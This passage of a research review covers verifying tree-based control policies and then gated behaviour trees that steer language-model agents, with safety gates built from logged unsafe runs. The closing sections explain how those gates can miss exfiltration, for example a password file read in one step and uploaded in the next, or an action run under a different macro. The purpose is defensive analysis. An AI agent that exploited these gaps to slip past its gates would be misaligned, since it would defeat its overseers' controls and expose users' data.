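König and colleagues start with a box that contains every permitted starting state. The tree's thresholds divide the box into pieces, each with a single action. At each step, the software uses the physics to compute where every piece moves, divides the results again, and checks whether any piece has left the safe region. Because it rounds the pieces up to slightly larger boxes, a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. The number of pieces can grow very fast. If each one split in two at every step, there would be about a trillion after forty steps. The software discards pieces that lie inside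 others with the same action, but it still often runs out of memory.

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand. König and colleagues automate the repair. Their software traces each failure back a number of steps, starts half of the new training runs from those earlier states, and then tries to verify the changed tree. They tested this on trees trained directly for reward, without an oracle. For cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 when retraining without those starting states. No tree was verified for all 200 steps, mostly because of the memory limit, and the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The method did better on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, the software proved that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps, compared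 with 46 without those starting states.

### Smaller trees

A smaller tree usually takes less computation to verify and is often easier to read, so several recent methods shrink a tree or search for a small one from the start.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the shallowest tree that is still close to optimal in a known model. In a model with 1.5 million states, the method cut the size of an existing tree by 90 per cent and lost 1 per cent of the best possible performance. *SPOT* (2025) proposes optimising a small tree directly for reward, without a neural oracle, because a small tree may perform better this way than as a rough copy of a complicated strategy.

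The conditions available to a tree can matter more than the search. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives an example in which a program chooses which type of fruit to pick. The standard conversion of its policy into a decision tree has 15 layers. When the engineers added the condition "this type has the most fruit left" and let the software search for a policy suited to that condition, it found within a minute a small tree that picks whichever type has the most fruit left.

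Pruning is riskier if the only safeguard is the average reward. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) count how often the policy visits each node, remove the least visited ones, and undo the change if the reward falls too far. In a simulated moon landing, the full tree had 1,024 leaves and an average reward of 236.5. The reward fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves but rose to 206.4 at 32. They measure the reward after each cut because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. This protects branches whose loss noticeably lowers the average, but it could miss a branch that prevents a crash in one run out of a million. A proof about the original tree therefore does not carry over to the pruned one. Merging two neighbouring leaves with the same action is harmless, because it doesn't change what the tree does.

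Some trees can be verified even though people can't read them. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the neural controllers of a team of simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 questions per drone. They checked the trees with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. This took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. Deeper trees, with about 4,200 questions, raised agreement with the neural controllers from 97.9 to 98.3 per cent but made the process 71 per cent slower. For human readers, they suggest extracting the parts of a tree that matter for collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

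### The limits of the model and the specification

A proof can cover situations that aren't in the training data, but its result depends on the model and the specification. In the drone example, PRISM put the probability of a collision among five drones at 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. This figure assumes that the drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that it may not hold if the drones start close together. To keep the calculation manageable, they modelled only two drones at a time in full and estimated the behaviour of the others from 1,000 simulated runs. They acknowledge that the result is not a guaranteed upper limit. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points, which contradicts their conclusion that the total would still be well below 1 per cent.

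The result also applies only to the trees, not to the neural networks they came from. If a tree and a network disagree in a share ε of states, the probability of a collision under the network can exceed the tree's by up to *H*ε, where *H* is the number of steps. Here that is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which sets no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks 10,000 times and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of runs. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove a limit on the probability of a collision. Engineers who deploy the tree itself avoid the problem.

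The specification can also be wrong, particularly if software writes it. A model checker cannot detect that a formula misstates what was intended, because it checks only the formula it receives. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for language-model agents, reports a benchmark in which language models translated plain English into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. This is a single benchmark, and the survey rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

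A good specification can reveal faults in situations that the recordings did not cover. Suppose the engineers of the table-clearing robot add the fact Rubbish? to their model and require that the robot never drops anything but rubbish into the bin. The model checker will return a counterexample in which the gripper holds a telephone and the lid is open, although no recording contained a telephone. The engineers can then add a Rubbish? check before DropInBin, and the new tree will pass. The tree still has no action for a telephone, so the robot will stand at the open bin holding the telephone.

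## Novel situations and the conflict between proof and adaptability

A robot standing at an open bin holding a telephone meets its specification, but it has stopped clearing the table. How a verified tree copes with something unexpected depends on what is new. The tree may already contain a suitable response, it may detect a problem but have no action that solves it, or its conditions may return the same values as in a familiar situation.

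### Three surprises at the table

A robot running the original table-clearing tree, which has no Rubbish? check, may meet a situation that neither of the two short recordings showed. After it has picked up an item and opened the bin, somebody might shut the lid, the bin might turn out to be full, or the item might be a telephone left among the cups.

| Surprise | Leaves that the next tick reaches, with their answers | What the root returns |
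|---|---|---|
| Somebody shuts the lid | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Success; BinOpen? Failure; OpenBin Running | Running |
| The bin is full | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Success; BinOpen? Success; DropInBin Failure | Failure |
| The item is a telephone | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Success; BinOpen? Success; DropInBin Running | Running, and Success once the table is clear |

The robot reopens the lid although nobody demonstrated this. The event is new, but the three conditions have the same values as they did in the first recording just before the person opened the bin.

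If the bin is full and DropInBin checks for room, the root returns Failure at every tick, because the tree has no action that would help, such as emptying the bin or fetching a bag. If DropInBin only opens the gripper, the cup may slide off the heap back onto the table, and the robot will keep picking it up and dropping it without the root ever returning Failure. If the cup rolls onto the floor and AllInBin? only checks that the table is empty, the root will even return Success. Whether a tree reports a problem therefore depends on how its leaves are programmed.

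The telephone is the most dangerous of these cases because nothing in the run shows that anything went wrong. The tree has no condition that distinguishes a telephone from a cup, so it returns Success each time the robot throws a telephone away, and a supervising program that reads only the tree's statuses can't detect the mistake. A full bin, by contrast, stops the robot at the first item that doesn't fit, and somebody will eventually check on it. If the robot's builders later learn a new tree from its successful runs, the runs in which it threw away a telephone will be used as good examples.

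Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a related fault in players trained on the Atari game Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier research found that trained players, including some with readable policies, relied on the opponent's paddle. If the opponent stands still while the ball approaches, the game becomes no harder for a person, but these players do worse. A motionless paddle still gives ordinary readings, so no single input is out of range.

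### Four meanings of adaptability

A static tree can react to a disturbance, for example by reopening the lid, if one of its conditions detects the disturbance and one of its actions remedies it.

A fixed behaviour tree can also generalise to new combinations of familiar facts. The table-clearing tree, for example, selects an action even in the two states missing from its recordings. Sometimes it is the system writing the trees that generalises. In *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026), language models learn invented physical rules, rank the objects in a scene by the order in which a robot should handle them, and, after further training, write a behaviour tree for the scene. The best models ranked objects about as well in new scenes as in those from their training text. But each tree is made for one scene, so a new scene requires another call to the model.

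Learning from experience is beyond a static tree, by definition. Cloete, Merkt and Havoutis, in *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees*, built a tree that does learn, for a four-legged robot with an arm that has to tighten valves. The robot can't tell how stiff a valve is until it starts turning. It can grip the valve head-on, which is fast but weak, or from the side, using the arm as a wrench, which is slow but strong. Before each attempt, the tree uses records of earlier attempts to choose the strategy *a* that solves

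min *t*(*a*, *s*) over all *a* in *A*_safe(*s*)

where *t* is the expected duration in situation *s* and *A*\_safe(*s*) is the set of strategies that the records suggest will stay within the safety limits. While the robot works, other conditions recheck these limits at every tick and stop the attempt if it exceeds one. Cloete and colleagues report that the robot always completed its tasks, up to 36 per cent faster than a baseline. If there are no records for a situation, the software puts every known strategy into *A*\_safe. In a new situation the robot therefore depends on the checks during the attempt.

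A static tree also can't invent an action. The valve-tightening tree can't either, even though it learns, because its designers supplied every strategy. If none is feasible, the tree exits with Failure. In the full-bin case, a tree would have to invent an action to clear the table without outside help.

### The trade-off argument

Three premises suggest that proof and adaptability conflict:

1. An exhaustive proof requires a policy that stays the same and a stated model of the world.
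2. A fixed tree can use only the conditions and actions it already has.
3. Some novel situations require other conditions or actions.

It follows that a fully verified static tree will fail in some novel situations.

Some specifications don't require a fixed policy, because engineers can prove a property of a changing policy as long as the property doesn't depend on the part that changes. For the valve robot, a model checker could assume that the robot may choose any strategy on each attempt. If it then proved that the robot stops every attempt that exceeds the effort limit, the proof would hold whatever the robot learned later. But it could not prove that the valve ever gets tight, since the robot might choose the weak grip every time. Proofs that a robot avoids some harm can therefore remain valid during learning more easily than proofs that it finishes a task, though both still depend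 on the model.

The second premise is true of any static tree, but a single action can produce many different movements. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose decision tree has six possible outputs, one of which is to plan a new route. The robot can use this output to drive around an obstacle it has never encountered, on a path nobody has recorded. Engineers who want to guarantee something about that movement therefore have to verify the planner as well as the tree.

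How often the third premise matters depends on the environment. In the simplified Pong used by Bastani and colleagues, the rules of the game covered everything that could happen, and their tree could not lose after it was repaired. Nobody can list in advance everything that people leave on household tables. The telephone requires a new condition, and the full bin requires a new action.

The conclusion follows, but "fail" can mean either not completing the task or violating the specification. With a full bin, the robot fails to clear the table, yet it still meets the specification that it never drops anything while the lid is shut. Proving that the tree avoids one kind of failure doesn't show that it avoids the other. The argument also overstates the role of proof in these failures. The same tree would fail in the same situations if nobody had verified it, because verification doesn't remove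 any of its conditions or actions. The tree is limited because it is fixed, and verification adds a reason to keep it fixed, since any edit may invalidate the proof.

Defenders of static trees can reply that many surprises are disturbances, which reactivity handles. For instance, Jain and colleagues' robot nearly always coped when they moved objects while it was working. This argument holds for a shut lid but not for a telephone.

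Another reply is that a safe stop may be good enough. Ceder and colleagues tested their finished trees on 100 warehouse layouts. In 28 of them, no route to the goal existed, and they counted a call for human help as the correct outcome. For such cases the tree needs only an action that calls a person and a condition that triggers it at the right time. But stopping must be safe in the current state, and the tree must detect that something is wrong. The table-clearing tree, for example, stops for the full bin but not for the telephone.

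### Neural policies under the same changes

The argument relies on comparing a static tree with an ideal that perhaps no existing policy reaches. Neural policies can respond to inputs in ways that nobody wrote down, but they don't necessarily respond well to new ones. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares several neural policies on real robots outside their training conditions, and all the policies had low success rates with unfamiliar objects.

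Blüml and colleagues tested game-playing agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stand still. In a separate study, more than 120 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and an altered version. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The neural agents had trained on 200 million frames, and most did much worse on the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the networks that learn from raw pixels, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Its average over the larger set still stayed above that of expert human players.

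Agents with decision trees lost the least, about 20 per cent overall, and less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. They still did badly on most changes to the gameplay itself. Their advantage may not come from the trees alone, because they received a list of on-screen objects and their positions, while the standard networks received pixels. Neural networks that received objects were also hardly affected by a change of colour.

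### Can simple structure generalise better?

A small program can hold only a few rules, so fitting its training data may require a rule that also works outside that data. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) tested this with small state machines in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*. In their main example, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The learned policy steers it forward and left until it is close to the car in front, then backward and right until it is close to the car behind, and repeats this until it can get out. The same rules work in a tighter space, with more repetitions.

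A behaviour tree would need some memory for this, such as a record of its last action, because the car's position in the middle of the space doesn't show which way to continue.

The state machines learned by imitating a teacher that used a model of the physics to find good sequences of actions. In each round, the teacher's actions also moved closer to what the state machine could express. For comparison, Inala and colleagues trained neural networks by trial and error, without such a model. They trained each policy five times, kept the version that did best in training, and measured how often it reached the goal safely in 1,000 test runs.

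| Task | Training | Test | State machine in the test | Neural network in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a parking space | 12–13.5 m between the parked cars | 11–12 m | always succeeded | poor |
| Flying past obstacles | 40 m course | 80 m course | some collisions near the end | poor |
| Flying past obstacles it can't sense | 60 m course | 120 m course | some collisions near the end | poor, as in training |
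| Swinging up a pendulum | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | always succeeded | good, but slower |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 5 seconds, pole length 0.5 | 300 seconds, pole length 1 | always succeeded | poor |
| Swimming with a jointed body | segments of length 1 | segments of length 0.75 | always succeeded | good, but slower |

In two further tasks, both kinds of policy generalised, so the networks coped with the change in four of eight tasks. Training the network on tighter parking spaces helped only up to a point. As the range of spaces widened, its results began to fall in both training and testing. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) also reports an advantage for structured policies. Its method combines programs with a state machine, and its performance fell less than that of the other methods tested when tasks were 2 to 16 times longer than in training.

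Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined such comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and argued that the networks often failed because of what they could observe or what they were rewarded for.

One of the comparisons used a racing simulator. A program learned on one track could finish others, while neural networks drove faster on the training track and crashed on the new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the reason. They trained networks with the reward

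β*v* cos θ − |*v* sin θ| − *v*|*d*|

where *v* is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and *d* its distance from the centre line. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5, so that driving fast along the track earned less. On the easier training track, the average lap rose from 54 to 77 seconds, compared with 61 for the program. Thirteen of 30 networks learned to finish this track, and of these, 76 per cent could also finish one new track and 69 per cent another. On a harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four went on to finish both new tracks. They were also faster than the program on that training track, so they did not generalise just by driving more slowly than it did.

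These percentages exclude the 17 and 11 networks that never learned to finish the training track. A team that trained only one network would probably get an unusable one, but would find out before trying it on a new track.

Another comparison used Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. The policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and then had to solve the same tasks on a 100 × 100 grid. In the original study, a network that saw the whole grid failed almost completely on the large one. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler network that, like the program, could sense only the cells around the robot, and they added the robot's last action to its input. The table gives average scores out of 1:

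| Task | Program, small grid | Program, large grid | Network that sees the whole grid, large grid | Network that senses nearby cells, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A robot that senses only nearby cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid as input has many more details that happen to match the correct action in training. A tree with a few well-chosen conditions also avoids these coincidental details, but the table suggests that much of the benefit comes from the choice of inputs. Limiting the inputs can also leave out the one fact that matters, as with the telephone.

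Results on the parking task were mixed. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks and tried each on 100 starting positions. The state machines' average success rate fell less between training and test, from 26 to 16 per cent, but the networks, which fell from 86 to 18 per cent, were still slightly ahead in the test. Two state machines solved every test case, which none of the networks did. These averages include every training run, whereas Inala and colleagues kept the best of five, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. For a builder who can test many candidates and keep one, the two perfect state machines matter more than the average.

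Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that programs can still have an advantage on tasks that require a data structure networks find hard to learn, such as a queue. Their example is a sparse maze, for which a language model wrote a program that searches outward from the robot's position. The program solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells every time, while a network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11. But this comparison controls for inputs less carefully than the Karel one. The program reads the complete map of walls, although Rajabpour and colleagues introduce the problem as one for an agent that senses only the cells around it.

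None of these tests required a condition or action that the structured policy lacked. They support the claim that a small policy can generalise to new combinations, but they do not affect the third premise of the trade-off argument.

### Distilled trees against their teachers

A distilled tree can outperform its teacher even when the environment has not changed. Ringer and Tokic found that most of their trees, before pruning, performed about as well as the original networks. The trees did much worse on two simulated running and walking robots and better on a simulated moon landing, possibly because the network had adapted too closely to its training. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that tree-based students outperformed a network that had not finished learning, and warns that a better-trained network might reverse the result. The network still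 chose partly at random among actions it rated as similar, while the students always chose the same action in the same state. The students had also learned only from moments when the grid was under strain. A higher score for the tree in an altered environment would therefore prove little without a comparison of how much each policy's score falls when the environment changes.

Ceder and colleagues come closer to a test in new surroundings. Their simulated robot uses a controller that plans only four seconds ahead and gets stuck in situations such as a parked vehicle blocking an aisle. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a report with about 40 facts and chooses one of six answers: replan, wait, turn to face the route, resume the route, call a person or continue. At first, a language model acted as the supervisor, and software turned its repeated answers into rules of a decision tree. After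 200 layouts, the team froze the tree and ran it without the model.

| Supervisor | Correct outcomes in 20 new layouts where the controller alone always failed | Correct outcomes in 100 further layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 95 |
| Language model at every step, three runs | 16, 15 and 18 | not reported |
| Frozen tree, three runs | 18, 19 and 18 | 96, 92 and 96 |

The tree did slightly better than the model it was distilled from, although 20 layouts is a small sample. Speed may have contributed, because the model's answers took effect about 1.6 seconds after the report and the tree's after 0.2 seconds.

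During training, the model also mistakenly taught the tree to wait whenever a pedestrian was on the route. Software that scored each answer by the robot's later progress rated this rule highly, because pedestrians usually walk on and the robot then moves again. When Ceder and colleagues reran each episode with "continue" in place of the wait, the robot arrived sooner in many cases. Trees trained without these reruns waited about 500 times over the 200 layouts, compared with 148 for the hand-written rules, and sometimes ran out of time. Such reruns need a simulator that reproduces the episode, and they can compare only outcomes that the simulator measures.

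The new layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts and rearranged walls, gates, pedestrians and broken-down vehicles, so they tested new combinations of familiar obstacles. The report also used the true map to check whether the route was blocked, and a real robot may not have that map. A wet floor would be new in the same way as the telephone, because the report has no entry for it and the tree would choose the same answer as on a dry floor.

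The frozen trees had a rule for 99 per cent of the reports in the 20 layouts. For the rest, the software returned "continue". This is fairly harmless here, because the controller treats obstacles as hard limits and the robot usually stands still. But Ceder and colleagues chose that default themselves, and it means the software returns "continue" both when the tree has no rule for a situation and when nothing is wrong.

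## Gated behaviour trees distilled from the logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing tool calls, such as a command to open a file or click a link, and reading each result before it writes the next. It has no fixed plan, and on a long task it can lose track of what it has already tried. Li and colleagues give the agent a plan in the preprint *Traversal-as-Policy*, in the form of a tree that software builds from the logs of earlier runs. The tree limits which step may come next, and the language model carries out the step. If the tree doesn't fit a task, the model works without it, whereas the warehouse robot of Ceder and colleagues fell back on a fixed answer.

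Li and colleagues call this a gated behaviour tree. Its nodes are steps that worked in earlier runs, and its gates are checks that can block a risky action. The software stores its position in the tree and moves from the current node to one of that node's children, whereas a classical behaviour tree starts again from the root at every tick.

### From tool calls to macros

The logs come from OpenHands, a platform that runs agents in a sandbox and records every tool call with its result. Software cuts each log into macros, which are stretches of tool calls that together accomplish one thing. Without using a language model, it cuts where something observable changes, for example when the agent first modifies a file, starts or ends a program, submits a form, moves to another website or switches to a different kind of tool.

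Take an invented log in which an agent repairs a program that misreads dates:

| Tool calls in the log | Change that ends the stretch | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code for "date", open two files | The agent modifies a file | Find the code that reads dates |
| Edit one of the files twice | A test program starts | Correct the code |
| Run the tests, read the output | The test program ends | Run the tests |

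GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, writes the short description of each macro. If a run was unsafe or included a risky action, the software generates the descriptions again with five different wordings of the instructions, and leaves the run out of the tree if their meaning changes.

Each successful run then becomes a path in the tree. If another run repaired code that formats prices, its macros may be near-copies of the ones above, and the software tries to merge them. It merges a new macro into an existing child of the same node only under three conditions:

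- Both macros used the same kinds of tools on the same kinds of resources and caused the same kinds of change.
- Their usage statistics, such as how often each tool occurs and how large the changes were, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92.
- Their descriptions, converted into vectors by a text-embedding model, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The software never merges a macro into a node that has its own gates, so that a gate made for one kind of step does not end up on another.

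A path keeps its steps in the order the agent took them, so two runs with the same steps in a different order produce two branches, as in the StarCraft tree. TraceCompiler orders two calls only if their arguments reveal a dependency. Li and colleagues acknowledge that as a tree grows, it becomes harder to audit and its nodes become harder to tell apart. They don't state how many logs they used or how many nodes their tree has, so readers can't judge whether a person could inspect it.

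### From unsafe runs to gates

Gates apply to high-risk actions: writing or deleting a file, starting a program, sending data over the network and reading sensitive files. Before each of these, the software compiles a structured record of the action from the state of the sandbox. The record contains the file path or web address, the program involved and up to four earlier high-risk actions from the same macro. A gate is a function that takes this record and returns either "allowed" or "not allowed", with a message for the model. The gate does not receive the model's description of the action, so a model misled by a malicious web page can't get the action allowed by describing it falsely.

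Global gates apply to every high-risk action, and a node's own gates apply only while the agent is carrying out that macro. An action *a* under macro *v* can go ahead only if all the gates of both kinds allow it:

Allowed(*a*, *v*) = all global gates accept *a* ∧ all gates of *v* accept *a*

Unsafe runs supply the gates for individual nodes. A run counts as unsafe if OpenHands' monitors, or the checks that come with a benchmark, flag at least one of its actions. The software then proceeds as follows:

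1. It replays the run in the sandbox and removes actions from both ends for as long as the violation still occurs. What remains might be three actions: reading a password file, packing it into an archive and uploading the archive.
2. It finds the macros that contain these actions.
3. A language model writes a short Python function that looks for the pattern in the structured record.
4. The software tests the function. It has to reject every unsafe record collected for it and may reject at most 2 per cent of a sample of harmless ones, or 1 per cent if the gate is global.
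5. The software attaches the accepted function to the macros it found.

The 2 per cent limit on false alarms applies to each gate separately, so many gates together can block a far larger share of harmless actions. Li and colleagues list this as a drawback of a growing tree.

Some gates use a neural network, Llama Guard, instead of a simple rule. If the danger is in the content of a message or a piece of code, the gate passes Llama Guard an excerpt of up to 1,000 characters to classify as safe or unsafe. With fixed settings, Llama Guard should classify the same excerpt the same way every time, but the classification can still be wrong.

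### How the tree steers the model

The first layer of the tree divides tasks into 21 families, such as editing code, filling in forms and analysing data. The software compares a new task with a few sample descriptions of each family and takes the highest similarity *s* for each. It converts these into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(*f*) = exp(*s*_f / 0.05) / Σ exp(*s*_g / 0.05)

where the sum runs over all families *g*. If the largest share is below 0.55, the tree abstains and the language model works on its own.

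Otherwise the model proposes each next step in a few words, and the software compares the proposal with the children of the current node. It ranks them by

score = similarity to the proposal + 0.5 × success rate in similar contexts

Suppose the model proposes to run all the tests. One child, "run the full test suite", has a similarity of 0.82 but a success rate of only 40 per cent, for a score of 1.02. Another, "run the test for the changed function", has a similarity of 0.74 and a success rate of 90 per cent, for a score of 1.19. The software picks the second, even though it is less similar to the proposal. The model then receives a summary of the task, the list of macros so far and a few notes on the current situation, and writes the tool calls only for this macro.

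How closely the proposal matches a child determines how far the software trusts the tree:

| Similarity of the best match | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.78 or more | The agent carries out the macro |
| 0.70 to 0.78 | The agent carries out the macro, and the software marks the step for later inspection |
| Below 0.70 | The tree stops steering for a limited number of steps, and the model explores on its own |

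An engineer can tell from the tree which steps may follow one another, but not which one the agent will take, because that choice depends partly on the model's proposal. The model also determines the exact commands within a macro.

When a run stalls, for instance because nothing in the sandbox has changed for three macros or gates keep blocking the same kind of action, the software looks for a path to the end of an earlier successful run with a similar task and situation. Each step adds 1 + 0.5 × its risk level to the path's score, and the software chooses the path with the lowest score. Three steps at risk level 0 score 3, while two steps at risk levels 2 and 1 score 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so it chooses the longer path. It considers paths of up to eight steps, and if it finds none, it ends the attempt and saves the run for later analysis.

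The list of macros also replaces the full transcript as the agent's memory. In a test on software repair tasks, an agent that could read only 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time solved 72.6 per cent with the list and 44.8 per cent with a shortened transcript.

### When a run counts as covered

Li and colleagues claim control over the course of a run only if the run is covered. In a covered run, the software assigned the task to a family with a share of at least 0.55 and never switched families, every step matched an existing child with a similarity of at least 0.70, and the model never had to explore on its own. These conditions apply to the whole run, so nobody can know that a run is covered until it is over. A run that matches for ten steps and fails at the eleventh is not covered, even though the tree determined most of it.

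The weakness of the family test is that it measures how much better one family fits than the others, not how well it fits. If a strange task has a similarity of only 0.30 to data analysis and 0.10 to each of the other 20 families, the formula gives data analysis a share of 73 per cent, and the tree takes the task on. But if a familiar task has a similarity of 0.80 to each of two families, each gets about 50 per cent, and the tree abstains.

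This matters because most abstentions seem to come from the family test. In the software-repair benchmark, 14 per cent of runs were outside coverage, but the model explored on its own in only 3.9 per cent of all runs. The remaining 10 per cent or so must have failed the family test or switched families partway through.

The matching test does use an absolute threshold, but it compares descriptions of steps, not states of the world. In the table-clearing example, the proposal "put the item in the bin" would match the tree perfectly whether the item was a cup or a telephone. A new situation can therefore count as covered even when it calls for a different action, as long as the model describes its next step in familiar words.

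### Offline repair

Li and colleagues tested the tree before and after a round of repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, reads the list of macros for each failed run that was covered and identifies the earliest macro after which a different choice might have helped. The software retrieves up to 50 successful runs of similar tasks, finds the most similar point in them and adds a new child to the tree there.

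A repair must meet two conditions. When the software replays earlier successful runs that went through the changed node, their success rate may fall by no more than 2 percentage points. The gates must also still reject every unsafe record they rejected before. Repairs can add gates but never remove or weaken one. In the main experiments, all repairs were made before testing and used only failures from other benchmarks, so the tree did not change during testing.

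### Results inside and outside coverage

The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Li and colleagues built the tree from six other benchmarks, ran every problem three times and took the majority result.

| System | Problems solved | Runs within coverage | Runs with a safety violation | Tokens per run |
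|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agent in OpenHands | 34.6% | – | 14 of 500 | 208,000 |
| The same with global gates | 38.8% | – | 4 of 500 | 196,000 |
| With the first tree | 50.2% | 84.4% | 2 of 500 | 148,000 |
| With the repaired tree | 73.6% | 86.0% | 1 of 500 | 126,000 |

Global gates prevented most of the violations but hardly changed how many problems the agent solved, because blocking a bad action doesn't supply a good one. The repairs raised the success rate more than the first tree had, but coverage rose by less than 2 points, so they must have improved the tree's choices on tasks it already covered.

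The same comparison on WebArena, a set of 812 website tasks, gives 19.7 per cent for the base agent, 19.3 with global gates, 53.0 with the first tree and 66.9 with the repaired tree. The tree for this test came from logs of MiniWoB++, a collection of short web exercises.

Separating the covered runs from the rest shows where the improvement comes from. GPQA, in the last row, is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

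| Benchmark | Share of runs within coverage | Success inside coverage, global gates only | Success inside coverage, repaired tree | Success outside coverage, global gates only | Success outside coverage, repaired tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 86.0% | 39.8% | 80.2% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| WebArena | 78.0% | 19.7% | 80.4% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| GPQA | 73.0% | 60.6% | 97.9% | 55.4% | 58.7% |

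On SWE-bench Verified, the tree doubled the agent's success rate on the problems it covered. It made no difference on the 70 uncovered problems, of which the agent solved 23 with the tree and 23 without. Without the tree, the agent did only slightly better on covered problems than on uncovered ones, so the tree did not simply pick the easy ones. When the logs don't cover a task, abstention prevents the tree from making the result worse, but success depends on what the base model can do by itself.

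Falling outside coverage is also a weak warning of failure. With the repaired tree, the agent failed on 132 problems, and 85 of them were inside coverage, so an operator who watched only the uncovered runs would miss almost two thirds of the failures. Compared with global gates alone, the tree turned 192 failures into successes and 18 successes into failures.

The thresholds for matching a step can be stricter or looser:

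| Thresholds | Coverage | Success inside coverage | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 and 0.76 | 89.4% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.70 and 0.78 | 86.0% | 80.2% | 73.6% |
| 0.72 and 0.80 | 82.1% | 82.7% | 73.5% |

The strictest setting covers about 36 fewer runs than the loosest and about 12 fewer successes, so roughly a third of these borderline runs succeeded. The agent succeeds about as often without the tree, which suggests that the tree hardly helps when the match is poor. This also explains why the overall result barely changes between settings.

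To test the tree in unfamiliar surroundings, Li and colleagues withheld entire code repositories or websites from the logs. In the withheld repositories, the agent solved 68.8 per cent of the SWE-bench problems with the tree and 33.2 per cent without it. On the withheld websites, it completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks with the tree and 18.4 per cent without it. The tools and kinds of task were still familiar, so these tests involved new combinations of familiar steps. Li and colleagues do not report coverage for these tests, so the tree may have abstained more often than usual in the new surroundings, or made more mistakes.

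The tree also works with other models and agents. In tests where the logs came from other tasks in the same benchmark, it raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from 14.0 to 58.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Three other software agents, SWE-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Aider, scored between 28.8 and 36.0 per cent without the tree and between 55.0 and 64.8 per cent with it.

### What "verifiable" means here

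Li and colleagues do not use a model checker, although the preprint's title calls the trees verifiable policies. They argue that formal proofs need a hand-made model of the environment, and that making one is impractical for most open-world tasks.

Their narrower guarantee is that once a gate has rejected a logged unsafe record, later versions of the gates must reject it too. They checked this on 18,400 records, and none got through after the repairs. None got through in a version without the replay tests either, as expected, because the repair procedure isn't allowed to weaken a gate. The check confirms that the software follows this restriction on repairs.

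The guarantee doesn't cover records outside the collection. Suppose an agent once uploaded a password file to a website. One gate might block every upload to that website, and another might block every upload of a password file to any address outside an approved list. Both reject the logged record and so meet the guarantee, but only the second would block the same upload to another unapproved website. The logs don't determine which gate to choose, just as they didn't determine whether a robot should throw away a telephone.

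A node's gates apply only while the agent is carrying out that node's macro, so a logged unsafe action can still go ahead under a different macro, or after the tree has abstained, unless a global gate blocks it. The rule against merging macros into gated nodes may make this worse, because a step from a later log that nearly matches a gated node becomes a separate node, and the merging rules don't require the new node to copy the existing one's gates.

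The record that a gate receives is also limited to at most four earlier high-risk actions, all from the current macro. If the agent reads a password file in one macro and uploads it in the next, the record for the upload won't include the read. This split could be common, because the software starts a new macro when the agent switches to another kind of tool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gates can miss dangers if recognising them requires a longer history, an understanding of outside content or knowledge of hidden side effects.

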